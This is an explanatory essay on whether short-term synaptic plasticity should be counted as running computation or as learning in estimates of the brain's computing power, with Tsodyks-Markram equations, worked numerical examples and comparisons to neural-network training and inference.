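# Short-term synaptic plasticity in estimates of the brain's compute: running computation or learning?

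## How brain compute is counted, and why fast synaptic change is hard to place

Short-term synaptic plasticity is a change in the strength of a connection between two neurons that recent activity causes and that fades within milliseconds to minutes. Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain usually count running the brain separately from the changes that experience makes to it. Short-term plasticity is hard to classify because it could reasonably be counted in either category.

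*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is one of the fullest attempts at such an estimate. The accounts below are Carlsmith's, and understanding them requires a little neuroscience and machine learning.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits near its end, and the tips of its branches (the terminals) meet other cells at junctions called synapses. An average neuron has about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses.

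Signals inside a neuron are electrical. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep different concentrations of ions on its two sides, which produces a voltage called the membrane potential. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to every terminal. A neuron's spikes are all roughly the same size, so most of the information is in their timing and frequency.

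At most synapses the spike itself goes no further. What crosses is a chemical:

1. The spike reaches the terminal and opens channels that let calcium in.
2. The calcium can cause small sacs, called vesicles, to merge with the membrane and release the transmitter they hold.
3. The transmitter drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometres and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron.
4. The receptors open ion channels there, and the receiving neuron's membrane potential moves a little up or a little down.

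Whether a spike triggers release is partly a matter of chance. The average probability at a single release site ranges from below 0.1 at some terminals to above 0.9 at others. How strongly the synapse transmits depends on this probability and on the number of vesicles ready for release, both of which can change from one spike to the next.

Modellers usually compress all of this into one number, the synaptic weight: the average effect of one spike at a synapse on the receiving neuron. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the simplest model built on it. If neurons 1 to N fire at rates x₁ to x_N, and w_ij is the weight of the synapse from neuron j to neuron i, then neuron i fires at the rate

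y_i = φ(Σ_j w_ij x_j)

The equation multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ that turns input into a firing rate. The x's and y's change from moment to moment, but the w's are constant in this equation.

Synapses in a real brain change over both short and long timescales. Long-term plasticity lasts from many minutes to years, and most neuroscientists consider it the main physical basis of learning. Tyulmankov gives short-term plasticity a different role. It can filter the signals that pass through a synapse, or it can contribute to working memory, in which the brain holds and uses information for seconds after its source has gone. This makes short-term plasticity hard to classify, because filtering sounds like part of a computation and memory sounds like storage.

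### Training and inference

Artificial neural networks use the same weighted sum, and their builders distinguish between training and inference. During training, a procedure adjusts the network's weights over many examples until its outputs are good enough. During inference, when people use the trained network, each new input produces a new set of activations (the values of the individual units, the counterpart of firing rates), while the weights normally stay fixed.

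A network with frozen weights can still use information from its recent past. A deployed language model can answer a question about something the user wrote ten minutes earlier without any change to its weights, because the earlier text is still part of its input and the model works from values computed from that text. So a network can retain information without changing its weights, and the fact that something holds a memory does not by itself show that it is learning.

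The two phases also require very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier from the 2010s, which needed about 1e10 (a 1 followed by ten zeros) arithmetic operations to classify one picture and about 1e19, a billion times as many, to train. The numbers are old and the ratio varies a great deal between systems, but in general there is a gap because training a network involves running it an enormous number of times. Engineers can count the two amounts separately because somebody decides when training stops.

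Nobody makes that decision for a brain, but theorists have often written as if somebody did, for good mathematical reasons. The Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, stores each memory as a pattern of activity. Its connections are set in advance so that the network, started from a damaged version of a pattern, moves towards the complete one. In the classical treatment, the connections stay fixed during recall and only the neurons change, which amounts to training followed by inference. *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (Hara and Kabashima, 2026) still treats this as a useful approximation, but one that theorists can no longer take for granted, because some synaptic processes change on timescales that overlap with the neurons' own computation.

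They then analysed a network in which a second set of connections keeps changing during recall. With a moderate amount of change, the network recovered the right pattern from worse cues and with more memories stored. With too much change, it stored the faulty cue instead. This is a mathematical model of idealised neurons, so it isn't evidence of how often either effect occurs in real brains. But it shows that one ongoing process can assist a computation and lay down a new trace at the same time, and that which effect dominates depends only on the strength of the process.

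### Counting operations

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations done per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored as digits and an exponent. FLOP/s doesn't measure whether a computer can store its data and move it quickly enough, and Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate.

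He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's task performance. A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour. He compares this to studying an old bridge to plan a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer. The answer is neither a minimum nor a measure of what is "equivalent" to a brain, and it assumes that somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to write.

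Of the four methods he considers, the one that bears on synapses starts from the brain's mechanisms and asks what it would take to model them well enough. It is a sum of three parts:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling mechanisms

Standard neuron signalling covers what happens when a spike arrives at a synapse and the "firing decision", the process that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes of its own. Learning covers changes to synapses and to neurons' electrical properties, as well as the growth and death of cells and connections, except where the compute for these is already counted under signalling. The remaining category ranges from slow chemical messengers to the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith acknowledges that this division isn't ideal.

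For synapses, the basic quantity is the spike through a synapse: the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Counting these takes two numbers. Most estimates put the human brain's synapses at 1e14 to 1e15. For the average firing rate Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives

1e14 × 0.1 = 1e13 and 1e15 × 1 = 1e15

or 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

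Several older estimates assumed firing rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate, mainly because the brain's energy is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex could sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may also overstate the average, because they tend to pick up the busiest cells and miss the many that hardly fire. If the true average were nearer 10, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

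The next step is to estimate how many FLOPs each spike through a synapse requires. The lowest defensible estimate is one. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, explained the reasoning to Carlsmith in conversations recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. The synapse's weight sets the size of the jump in the receiving neuron's voltage, and adding that jump to the existing voltage is one addition. Marblestone thought 10 to 100 FLOPs more likely, since the size of the jump could depend on several other things, including the recent pattern of spikes at that synapse. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOPs, so his estimate for synaptic transmission is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

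Event-based counting counts operations only when a spike arrives. Time-step counting instead counts an update at every synapse in every small interval, whether or not a spike arrives. With one-millisecond intervals, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes arriving at synapses, even before counting the operations in each update. Carlsmith defends event-based counting for simple models in which the weight stays constant between spikes. With short-term plasticity, the weight gradually returns to its resting value between spikes. This somewhat weakens the case for event-based counting, unless the model can compute the whole change in one step when the next spike arrives.

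### A synapse that transmits and stores at once

Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through a synapse that strengthens with use. A fires a quick burst of spikes, stays silent for a second, then fires once more. The burst left some calcium in the terminal, so the synapse releases more transmitter for this last spike than it would have after a long rest. To use invented figures, a spike might normally raise B's voltage by 0.5 millivolts, while this one raises it by 0.7.

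One can describe the event as signal processing. B's input depended on A's latest spike and recent firing, much as an electronic filter's output depends on its recent input, and we don't usually say that a filter has learned. But the extra 0.2 millivolts also carry information about a burst more than a second earlier. Experience changed the connection in a way that affected its later behavior, and we would call that change a memory if it had lasted a year.

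Both descriptions are correct, and they refer to the same calcium in the same terminal. Machine-learning terms don't settle the question either. The synapse's strength acts as a weight in the equation above, since it scales what passes from one neuron to another, but it rises and fades about as quickly as an activation. Marblestone called Carlsmith's signalling category "fast, real-time computation", and on speed alone the strengthened synapse would seem to belong there, but Carlsmith lists short-term plasticity under learning.

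Part of the trouble is that three different questions get run together here.

Experiments are needed to find out how much a synapse's strength changes after a burst of activity, how quickly the change fades, and whether anything downstream depends on it. Labelling the change "computation" or "learning" doesn't answer these questions. The speed of the change does seem to matter to its function, at least in models. In the simulated circuits of *Plasticity timescale drives distinct computational roles in excitatory-inhibitory circuits* (2025), slow plasticity followed the average input and worked like a general volume control on the connections, while fast plasticity produced quite different behaviour. However, those simulations scaled all the connections between two populations of neurons together, so they can't show what a change at a single synapse contributes.

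Whether fast synaptic change counts as learning depends on how we define learning. We could go by how long the change lasts, or by whether it outlasts the task. We could also ask whether it links the activity of two neurons, as learning does in the classic theories, or only reflects how active the sending neuron has been. These criteria can conflict for a single synapse. *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) builds on the discovery of a short-term change that requires coincident activity, so the change is brief even though its trigger resembles that of learning.

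The compute needed to model short-term synaptic plasticity depends on how many operations each update takes and how often updates have to happen, not on whether the process is called learning or computation. Marblestone said of synapses in general that much complicated learning might go on inside them and still add little to the compute needed per millisecond, if the weights change slowly. The compute is more likely to rise when a model has to calculate something at about every spike. He added that this could be true of some undisputed learning rules, which may need quick calculations to set internal markers at the synapse long before those markers have any effect. Short-term plasticity changes with individual spikes, and the standard equations for it, the Tsodyks-Markram model, track two changing variables at every synapse. The common assumption that learning is slow and so needs little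 compute is therefore no reason to leave short-term plasticity out of an estimate.

Whether short-term plasticity is labelled as signalling or learning hardly matters for a complete estimate. If modelling it takes, say, five extra FLOPs per spike, moving them from the learning entry to the signalling entry doesn't change the total, provided nobody counts them twice. But the label can matter to someone who asks only what it would take to run an adult brain through an afternoon's work. By analogy with inference in a trained network, they may leave out the learning entry altogether. If the five FLOPs are in that entry, they go uncounted, and the remaining model may be unable to do the parts of the work that relied on them.

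## How a synapse changes from one spike to the next

At many synapses, short-term changes are large enough and last long enough to affect what neurons do, so a model may not be able to leave them out safely. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity*, Zucker and Regehr (2002) describe synapses where the second of two closely spaced spikes produces a response up to five times as large as the first, and others that take minutes to settle after a long burst.

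### Calcium and the releasable pool

The concentration of free calcium in a resting terminal is roughly 30 to 100 nanomolar. When a spike opens the calcium channels, the concentration right beside them jumps to 10 micromolar or more, at least a hundred times the resting level. The chance that a vesicle fuses with the membrane rises with about the third or fourth power of this local concentration (Hennig, 2013, *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity*). Doubling the local calcium therefore makes release around 8 to 16 times as likely, if the chance was small to begin with. Within tens of milliseconds, the calcium spreads through the whole terminal and thins out. The calcium that remains there for a while is called residual calcium.

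There may be hundreds of vesicles near a release site, but most are in reserve. Only the few already docked at the membrane and prepared for fusion can respond immediately to a spike. These make up the readily releasable pool. Zucker and Regehr collected estimates of its size: 7 or 8 vesicles per release site at two kinds of synapse in the cerebellum, about 10 in part of the hippocampus, and 130 in the light-sensitive rod cells of a cat's eye.

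A pool of ten vesicles doesn't last long, and as it shrinks each spike releases less. This is the usual explanation of depression. At the climbing fibre synapse in the cerebellum, a single spike is enough to halve the response to the next one. The pool then refills from the reserve, often with a time constant of several seconds. (After one time constant, about 37% of the original shortfall remains, and after three, about 5%.)

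Refilling can be much faster than that. When experimenters raised the calcium around the climbing fibre synapse, much of the recovery took less than 100 milliseconds. Loading the terminal with EGTA, a chemical that binds residual calcium, eliminated the fast recovery but didn't change the first response. Residual calcium therefore seems to speed up refilling, at least at some synapses.

Vesicle depletion can't explain all depression either. If it did, synapses that release more at the first spike should depress more, but at certain synapses of the sea slug *Aplysia*, the amount of depression is unrelated to the initial release. Zucker and Regehr think release sites there probably switch off for a time. At other synapses, transmitter acts on the terminal that released it and reduces later release, or receptors on the receiving neuron stop responding for a while. A few synapses, such as those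 on a muscle that opens the crayfish claw, hardly depress at all, presumably because they replenish their vesicles between spikes.

### Facilitation, augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation

Residual calcium also makes the next spike more effective. Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi produced the classic evidence by bathing the junction between nerve and muscle in calcium-free fluid and supplying calcium through a fine pipette at chosen times. An impulse that arrived while calcium was absent released no transmitter and did not strengthen the response to the next impulse.

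Later experiments by Zucker and colleagues showed that the calcium has to be present during the second response. They injected terminals of *Aplysia* and crayfish with a chemical that binds calcium tightly once ultraviolet light hits it. They then stimulated the neuron with a burst, waited, and switched on the light. The strengthening shrank, even though the burst that caused it was already over.

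How residual calcium strengthens release is less clear. It adds to the new calcium at the site that triggers release, but this effect is so small that it must also act on something more sensitive. Zucker and Regehr calculated the effect for a local peak of 20 micromolar and a generous 1 micromolar of residual calcium. If release depends on the fourth power of calcium concentration, it should grow by a factor of about (21/20)⁴, an increase of roughly 20%, whereas real synapses can strengthen tenfold. Using lower, measured values of residual calcium, *A theory of synaptic transmission* estimates that this mechanism could add at most about 2%.

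The protein synaptotagmin 7 is one candidate, but its importance seems to vary between synapses. *Drosophila Synaptotagmin 7 negatively regulates synaptic vesicle release and replenishment* reports that fruit flies lacking the protein still show robust facilitation, with the ratio of second to first response only 22% to 31% lower in one comparison. *Translating neuronal activity at the synapse* points out that facilitation outlasts the residual calcium at several synapses, so the calcium probably triggers a further change in the terminal that lasts longer than the calcium itself.

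Facilitation usually fades with a time constant of about 100 milliseconds. Augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation (a "tetanus" is a long, rapid train of stimuli) fade more slowly. Each spike adds only 1% to 15% to the synapse's strength, but these additions last so long that a train of several hundred spikes can increase the response many times over. Depression often hides this increase until the train ends and the vesicle pool refills.

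| Process | Usual explanation | Typical time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Residual calcium raises the chance of release | About 100 ms; some synapses have one component of tens of ms and another of hundreds |
| Depression | Fewer vesicles are ready for release | Often several seconds to recover, but 0.1 to 0.2 s at some cortical synapses |
| Augmentation | A slower effect of residual calcium | 5 to 10 s |
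| Post-tetanic potentiation | A still slower effect, after long trains | 30 s to several minutes |

### Why two synapses can treat the same spikes differently

Most synapses combine several of these processes, in proportions that depend on the cells involved. Markram, Pikus and colleagues (1998), in *Potential for multiple mechanisms, phenomena and algorithms for synaptic plasticity*, describe connections in layer 5 of the rat cortex between pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons. All of these connections depressed, but the first spike used anywhere from 10% to 95% of a connection's available strength.

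The terminals of these synapses seem to lack a strong facilitating mechanism. A common view was that such synapses depress simply because they release so much at the first spike, and that they would facilitate if they released less. The group tested this at 14 connections by lowering the calcium in the surrounding fluid. The first responses became much smaller, but no significant facilitation appeared.

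Whether a synapse depresses or facilitates also depends on the receiving cell. In the sensory cortex, synapses from one pyramidal cell to another generally depress, while synapses from pyramidal cells onto inhibitory neurons that produce somatostatin facilitate. The effect of a burst in one axon can therefore fade in one neighbour and grow in another. As part of the explanation, *Target cell-specific synaptic dynamics of excitatory to inhibitory neuron connections* cites work in rodents on Elfn1, a protein made by the receiving cell that influences how the sending terminal releases transmitter.

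Cell type still leaves much of the variation between synapses unexplained. In *A computational theory of short-term synaptic plasticity*, Soldado-Magraner, McDowell and colleagues (2026) used the Allen Institute's recordings of mouse and human cortex to test whether two synapses of the same class behave more alike if they share a sending or receiving neuron. They found no significant differences. The responses to eight rapid spikes correlated at 0.75 for pairs that shared a sender, 0.66 for pairs that shared a receiver, and 0.71 for pairs that shared neither.

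Soldado-Magraner and colleagues propose that each synapse learns its own pattern of facilitation and depression over the long term. The recordings are compatible with that, but also with variation unrelated to learning. Even if the proposal is right and learning makes a synapse facilitate, it would still be a separate question whether a particular two-second episode of facilitation counts as learning.

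Synapses also differ between species, which matters for an estimate of the human brain. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that connections between pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex depressed without any strengthening and recovered within half a second of a rapid train of spikes. Rodent synapses recovered more slowly. Human synapses from pyramidal cells onto one type of inhibitory neuron also had about four docked vesicles at each active zone (the patch of membrane where release happens), compared with one in rats.

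### The Tsodyks-Markram equations

The standard model describes these changes with two variables per synapse. The first, x, is the fraction of the synapse's transmitter that is available for release, which equals 1 after a long rest. The second, u, is the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases. Depression is a fall in x, and facilitation is a rise in u.

Between spikes, both variables drift back to their resting values:

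du/dt = (U − u)/τ_F

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_D

U is the resting value of u, τ_F is the time constant with which facilitation fades, and τ_D is the time constant with which the supply of transmitter recovers. When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

1. u jumps to u + U(1 − u). The factor (1 − u) makes the jumps smaller as u grows, so u never exceeds 1.
2. The synapse releases the amount ux, using the new u, and the receiving neuron's response is A·u·x.
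3. x drops by the same amount, to x − ux.

A is the response the synapse would produce if it released all its neurotransmitter at once. A simpler model would treat the product A·u·x as a constant synaptic weight.

The variable u may represent the probability of release and x the state of the vesicle pool, though Markram and colleagues accept this interpretation of u only where all the change happens in the sending terminal. They also note that a fitted τ_F may average over fast facilitation and part of augmentation. This probably helps to explain why modellers often set τ_F to a second or more, although Zucker and Regehr give about 100 milliseconds for facilitation alone.

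### A burst, a silence and a test spike

A synapse with U = 0.2, τ_F = 1.5 s and τ_D = 0.2 s has facilitation that fades slowly and transmitter that recovers quickly. In this example, it has been resting, so u = 0.2 and x = 1. Three spikes then arrive 50 milliseconds apart, followed by 500 milliseconds of silence and one test spike.

At the first spike u jumps to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the synapse releases 0.36 of its supply and x falls to 0.64. Over the next 50 milliseconds u slips back only slightly, to 0.35, while x recovers to 0.72. The later spikes follow in the same way:

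| Spike | Time | u before the jump | u after the jump | x before release | Amount released (ux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 ms | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Second | 50 ms | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Third | 100 ms | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Test | 600 ms | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

During the burst the synapse appears to weaken slightly, because the shrinking supply outweighs the rise in u. By the time of the test spike the supply is almost back to normal but u is still high, so the synapse releases 0.54, which is 1.5 times what it released after a long rest. It would release 0.51 if the test spike came one second after the burst, and 0.40 after three seconds. The synapse has kept a trace of the burst while the sending neuron was silent, but the trace doesn't affect the receiving neuron until another spike arrives.

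Markram and colleagues recorded this behavior in a real connection between two neurons in layer 4. Its responses shrank during a rapid train of spikes but came back strengthened after a rest of 500 milliseconds. Their fit gave U = 0.37, τ_F = 500 ms and a recovery time of 125 ms.

A depressing synapse also keeps a trace of recent spikes, but the trace weakens the next response instead of strengthening it. Suppose facilitation is negligible, every spike releases half of the available transmitter, and τ_D is 0.8 s. The same three spikes then release 0.50, 0.27 and 0.15 of the full supply, and the test spike releases 0.27, a little over half of what a rested synapse would release.

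Strong depression also makes a synapse poor at reporting steady firing rates. In the pure depletion model that Hennig describes, the average supply under steady firing settles at

x = 1/(1 + pντ_D)

where p is the fraction released per spike and ν is the number of spikes per second. With p = 0.5 and τ_D = 1 s, doubling the rate from 10 to 20 spikes per second raises the total transmitter released per second by only 9%. A sudden change in rate still gets through, because the supply takes time to adjust.

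The order of the steps at a spike affects how much the synapse releases. *Short-term plasticity*, a documentation page for the neural simulator Brian, calculates the release before u jumps. With the constants used above, the four spikes would release 0.20, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.45, so the synapse would appear to strengthen throughout the burst. Musacchio's *Short-term depression (STD) and short-term facilitation (STF)* (2026) updates u before release but lets it decay to zero between spikes, which happens to give the same four numbers. Every version keeps the trace, but a value of U fitted with one can't simply be copied into another.

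### What the synapse has to keep track of

These equations contain no term for the receiving neuron's voltage, spikes or anything else about it, so u and x would follow the same course whether that neuron stayed silent or fired constantly. The trace therefore records that the sending neuron was active recently, but holds no information about whether the two neurons were active together.

The Tsodyks-Markram model is a simplification that leaves out several influences on a synapse. Zucker and Regehr describe receiving neurons that release chemical messengers, including the brain's own cannabinoids, which travel backwards across the synapse and reduce transmitter release. Transmitter from neighbouring inhibitory cells can weaken a synapse for seconds, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) can also influence it.

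The equations also have an exact solution between spikes, so a simulation doesn't need to update u and x in small time steps. Both equations have the form dz/dt = (z_rest − z)/τ, where z is u or x, so the gap between z and its resting value shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. After a time Δt, the gap is e^(−Δt/τ) times its original size.

Let u_n be the value of u that spike n uses, after its jump, and let x_n be the supply just before that spike's release. Immediately afterwards the supply is x_n(1 − u_n). If the next spike comes after an interval Δt, u has by then relaxed to

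v = U + (u_n − U)e^(−Δt/τ_F)

and the new spike raises it to

u_(n+1) = v + U(1 − v)

The supply has meanwhile recovered to

x_(n+1) = 1 − [1 − x_n(1 − u_n)]e^(−Δt/τ_D)

The second row of the table is a quick check: x = 1 − (1 − 0.64) × e^(−0.25) = 0.72. (The matching formula in Markram and colleagues has u_(n+1) where this one has u_n, which conflicts with their own rule that each spike uses up the fraction it releases.)

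A program therefore has to store only u, x and the time of the last spike, and it can wait until the next spike to update the synapse. The weight recovers gradually between spikes, but that alone doesn't require an estimate to count operations at every time step.

### How well the model fits recordings

Hennig reports that depletion alone fits some depressing synapses very well. These include the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing pathway, which experimenters stimulated with lifelike patterns of spikes. At many other synapses, the response falls more slowly with rising firing rate than depletion predicts. Adding facilitation to the model corrects much of this mismatch, and in a broad survey of cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, the combined model could fit very different kinds of behaviour.

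The model can fit the data well even when its constants are wrong. Costa, Sjöström and van Rossum (2013) found in *Probabilistic inference of synaptic dynamics in neocortical microcircuits* that the usual least-squares method of fitting the model can give erratic values for typical synapses, and they proposed a Bayesian method instead. Markram and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a synapse releases with probability 0.5 and never depresses. The fitted U for that synapse would be 1, which has no real meaning there. Published values of τ_F therefore deserve some caution, especially when an argument depends on whether a trace lasts half a second or two seconds.

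The equations describe average responses, whereas a release site either releases a vesicle or doesn't. Markram and colleagues averaged 40 repetitions for some of their traces. The difference between the average and a single response matters most when a connection has very few release sites. *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units* notes that connections between two regions of the hippocampus often have just one.

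Suppose the worked example describes a site with a single vesicle. The test spike then has a 54% chance of releasing it after the burst, compared with 36% after a long rest. One release or failure is weak evidence of which history the synapse had. But if 100 independent synapses had the same history, about 54 would release after the burst and about 36 after a rest, with a typical random variation of about 5 either way. A receiving neuron could detect that difference, so it makes more sense to think of the trace as held across many synapses than as a reliable memory in each.

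The model also assumes a single pool of releasable transmitter that refills at a fixed rate, but there may be several pools with different release probabilities, and refilling tends to speed up with use. Simple depletion models therefore predict far too little transmission during long spike trains. Hennig describes a correction that adds a third variable, which jumps at each spike, raises the refilling rate, and decays with a time constant of 10 to 100 milliseconds. The corrected model reproduces the behaviour of the calyx of Held fairly accurately. Models of other synapses also need a slow fall in release probability over several seconds.

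The model may have the wrong mechanism for facilitation in the rat prefrontal cortex. *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* attributes facilitation there to release sites that fill beyond their resting level with the help of synaptotagmin 7, but x can never exceed 1. A model can still predict responses well when it has their cause wrong, and a compute estimate depends on the prediction. The wrong mechanism is more likely to cause errors when the equations are used outside the conditions in which they were fitted, for example to predict the effect of a drug or a missing protein.

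### From brain slices to living brains

Most of the measurements come from thin slices of brain tissue in a dish. Markram and colleagues used slices from 13- to 15-day-old rats, at 30 to 32 °C. Human tissue comes from surgery, and the 27 human connections in *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex*, for example, came from patients with tumours or epilepsy. A slice keeps many local connections intact, but its chemistry and level of activity differ from those of a working brain.

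The fluid around a slice usually contains more calcium than the fluid around neurons in a living animal, which makes release more likely. This can change whether a synapse appears to strengthen or weaken during a burst. If U in the worked example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the three spikes of the burst release 0.19, 0.23 and 0.24, so the synapse now strengthens, and the test spike releases 0.33, which is 72% more than after a rest. Something similar seems to happen at the calyx of Held. It depresses strongly in ordinary slices, but recordings in living animals found no sign that depression affected its responses, and lowering the calcium around slices reproduced that result. We can't assume that every synapse would change in this way, because the layer 5 connections still didn't facilitate in low calcium.

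Neurons in a living brain also fire when there is nothing to signal, so their synapses may never reach the rested state in which most slice experiments begin. This hardly matters at an average of 0.1 spikes per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, because u in the example would average 0.22 instead of 0.20. At 1 spike per second, the high end, u would average about 0.38. The same burst would then raise the response to the test spike by roughly a quarter instead of a half, because the synapse would already be partly facilitated.

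## The view that fast synaptic change is part of running computation

Even in a living brain, where a synapse may never be fully rested, each spike's effect depends on the spikes just before it. Any model with constant synaptic weights will therefore get some responses wrong within milliseconds. This is the simplest reason to count short-term plasticity as running computation, the processing that turns current input and state into output.

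The form of the equations also supports this view. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike raises u and lowers x by a fixed rule, and both variables then gradually return to their resting values. The constants U, τ_F, τ_D and A do not change, so a burst of spikes preserves any adjustments that long-term plasticity has made to them over the years.

A recurrent neural network keeps information in much the same way. This is an artificial network whose units feed back into one another. At each step it combines the latest input with its own previous activations, known as the hidden state:

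new hidden state = F(old hidden state, input)

Training sets the weights inside F. When people run the trained network, only the hidden state changes. A synapse that receives a spike fits the same pattern:

new (u, x) = G(old (u, x), time since the last spike)

with U, τ_F and τ_D as the constants inside G.

In *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation*, Liu and Grollier (2026) sort the variables of a network with changing synapses by whether they change during inference and whether they persist from one example to the next. By these criteria, brief synaptic changes belong with neural activity, since the short-term state of the synapses and neural activity both change during inference and don't persist. The learned weights stay fixed during inference and persist across examples.

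Natschläger, Maass and Zador (2001), in *Efficient temporal processing with biologically realistic dynamic synapses*, built a network on this division. Training adjusted four constants at each synapse, which set its overall strength and its facilitation and depression. The constants then stayed fixed, while each synapse's strength changed with its input. A network with ten hidden units and 80 adjustable constants learned to imitate filters whose output depended on products of earlier inputs. It also slightly outperformed an earlier design with 130 adjustable parameters on the task used to test that design. Good performance required training both the overall strengths and the constants for facilitation and depression.

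Some neuroscientists describe real circuits in similar terms. Buonomano and Maass (2009), in *State-dependent computations*, count short-term plasticity among the "hidden" states that interact with each new stimulus. Abbott and Regehr (2004), in *Synaptic computation*, go further and suggest that the states of a circuit's synapses might describe it better than the firing of its neurons does, because it has many more synapses than neurons.

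### What changing synapses do to a signal

*How do short-term changes at synapses fine-tune information processing?* (2012) notes that people often regard short-term plasticity as just a consequence of how synapses are built. If the changes serve no function, a model could perhaps replace each synapse's changing strength with its average and still match the brain's task performance. The case for counting the changes as part of running computation is much stronger if they have an identifiable function.

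One computation that fast synaptic change may perform is gain control. A cortical neuron receives spikes from thousands of others, some firing less than once per second and some more than 200 times. If synaptic weights were constant, changes in the fastest inputs would mask changes in the slow ones. *Synaptic depression and cortical gain control* (1997) used a model based on measurements in rat visual cortex to show how depression could prevent this.

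The depletion formula x = 1/(1 + pντ_D) explains the effect. At high firing rates, x is roughly proportional to 1/ν, so a synapse that receives ten times as many spikes releases about a tenth as much for each. If the rate suddenly rises by Δν, the extra release per second is p·x·Δν until the supply adjusts, which is roughly proportional to Δν/ν, the percentage change. With p = 0.5 and τ_D = 1 s, the numbers come out as follows, in multiples of the synapse's full supply per second:

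| Change in firing rate (spikes per second) | Increase | Extra release with a constant weight | Extra release with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 100 to 150 | 50% | 25 | 0.49 |
| 100 to 105 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.05 |

Inhibition can also reduce a neuron's responses, but it affects all the inputs together, whereas depression adjusts each one separately. Abbott and Regehr describe a possible use for this in birds' hearing. Certain neurons locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, and louder sounds make the inputs to these neurons fire faster. Depression could cancel out the increase, so that loudness wouldn't disturb the estimate of location.

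Synapses also filter spikes by their rate. Abbott and Regehr show recordings from three synapses that received the same irregular train, averaging 20 spikes per second. In the cerebellum, the climbing fibre synapse depressed during rapid firing and recovered in the gaps, so it acted as a low-pass filter, favouring low rates, while the parallel fibre synapse facilitated and favoured high rates. A synapse in the hippocampus responded best to rates in between. Synapses from the same axon can also filter differently. According to *Target-cell-specific short-term plasticity in local circuits*, pyramidal cells excite one type of inhibitory neuron most effectively with the first few spikes of a train, and another type only after several spikes in quick succession. *Synaptotagmin 7 Sculpts Short-Term Plasticity at a High Probability Synapse* describes a single cortical synapse where facilitation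 and depression together weaken the response to a middle band of rates.

"Low-pass" is ambiguous here, because "frequency" can mean the rate of the spikes or the speed at which that rate changes. Rosenbaum, Rubin and Doiron (2012), in *Short Term Synaptic Depression Imposes a Frequency Dependent Filter*, studied the speed of the changes. In their model with random vesicle release, depression suppressed information carried by slow changes more than information carried by fast ones. A model of the average response transmitted both equally well, and this difference between the models remained even with large numbers of synaptic contacts. So a simulation that tracks only average values of u and x may leave out part of the filtering.

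Filtering of this kind lets a circuit detect bursts and onsets. Abbott and Regehr simulated a depressing synapse and a facilitating synapse receiving the same spike train. The depressing synapse's chance of release dropped to zero after each successful release and recovered with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. The facilitating synapse's chance of release started at zero, rose by a tenth of its remaining distance to 1 at each spike, and decayed with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. Under this rule, one isolated spike raises the chance to 0.10, and five spikes 10 milliseconds apart raise it to 0.30. Both synapses transmitted about a quarter of the spikes, but the depressing synapse was more likely to transmit those that followed a pause, and the facilitating synapse those that followed a burst.

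With two facilitating synapses as input, a simulated neuron fired late in a burst. With two depressing synapses it fired after pauses, and with one of each it never fired. *Short-term synaptic plasticity as a temporal filter* notes that many neurons that prefer slow stimuli still respond strongly to the start of a fast one. Depression may explain this combination, because a depressing synapse begins each train at full strength.

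These effects depend on fairly rapid firing. Carlsmith uses an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and the simulated depressing synapse recovers to more than 99% of its strength after a one-second pause. So a constant weight would be enough to model isolated spikes at such a synapse. The changes matter most in bursts and during strong stimulation, when neurons fire much faster than their average rate.

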